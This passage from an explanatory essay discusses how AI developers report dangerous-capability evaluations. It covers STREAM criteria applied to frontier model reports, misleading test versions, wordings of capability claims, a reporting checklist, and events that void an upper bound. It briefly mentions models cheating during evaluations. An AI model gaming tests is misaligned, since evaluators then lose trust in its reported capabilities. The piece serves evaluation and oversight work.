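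Reed and colleagues, all three of whom also helped write STREAM, applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation or specified concretely what would have falsified its conclusions about the model's abilities. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and their practice may have changed since.

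A missing detail can make a result look like an upper bound when it isn't one. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which seemed to show that o3 was no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have been unable to measure further improvement.

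The wording of the conclusion matters as much as the details. Here are five things that M's developer could write:

| Wording | What the developer has claimed |
|---|---|
| "M does not have this capability." | An upper bound for every set-up, which no test can support |
| "We found no evidence that M has reached the threshold." | Very little, since a developer that ran no tests could write the same |
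| "M did not reach the threshold in our tests." | A result, which readers can interpret if they know the set-up |
| "We cannot rule out that M has reached the threshold." | No upper bound, so the developer should act as if M had reached it |
| "We judge that a group with $500 per network and no access to the weights could not reach the threshold with M before April." | An upper bound for a stated attacker and period, which others can dispute |

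OpenAI said that gpt-oss stayed below High even after fine-tuning for dangerous tasks. This is better than saying only that the model "has not reached High", because readers know which condition the claim covers. METR was more open about its doubts in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, where it stated the weakness of its estimates along with its conclusion.

### A checklist, and when an upper bound expires

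Before publishing a result, evaluators should check that the report includes:

- the decision that the result is for, and the threat model
- the model version, the dates of testing and the safeguards that were switched off
- any fine-tuning, including the data, or who refused to allow it
- the agent software, tools, internet access and human help
- the token budget, number of attempts and feedback
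- the time and skill that went into elicitation, and how many set-ups the team tried
- the number of tasks and runs, and the score with its interval
- the scores under at least one weaker and one stronger set-up
- every repair, exclusion and case of cheating, with the score before and after
- the lower bound, in one sentence with its conditions
- for any upper bound, whom it covers, the premises it needs and what result would have refuted it
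- the date and the events that would end the upper bound.

A lower bound for a fixed set of weights stays valid over time. M will still be able to solve those 18 tasks in five years if someone runs it with the same software and budget. An upper bound goes out of date because it depends on what people know and can afford.

Redwood Research recommends treating a changing situation as a series of fixed periods and testing the model again in each. This works only while the weights stay secure. To establish a lasting upper bound, a developer that has published the weights would need a red team stronger than the whole machine-learning research community. It probably can't assemble one, so it should be very reluctant to claim such a bound.

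Suppose a stronger red team had failed and the developer of M, still a hosted model, had published an upper bound for the criminal group. It should withdraw the claim after six months, when the next evaluation is due, or earlier if any of these things happens:

- Tokens fall from $5 to $2 per million, so that $500 buys five attempts of 50 million tokens.
- Someone releases agent software that beats the evaluators' own on their practice tasks.
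- The developer trains M further, offers fine-tuning or publishes the weights.
- Someone steals the weights.
- A customer or attacker gets M to do something that the upper bound was supposed to exclude.

The developer should make a named person responsible for watching for these events, and give that person the authority to order a new test.
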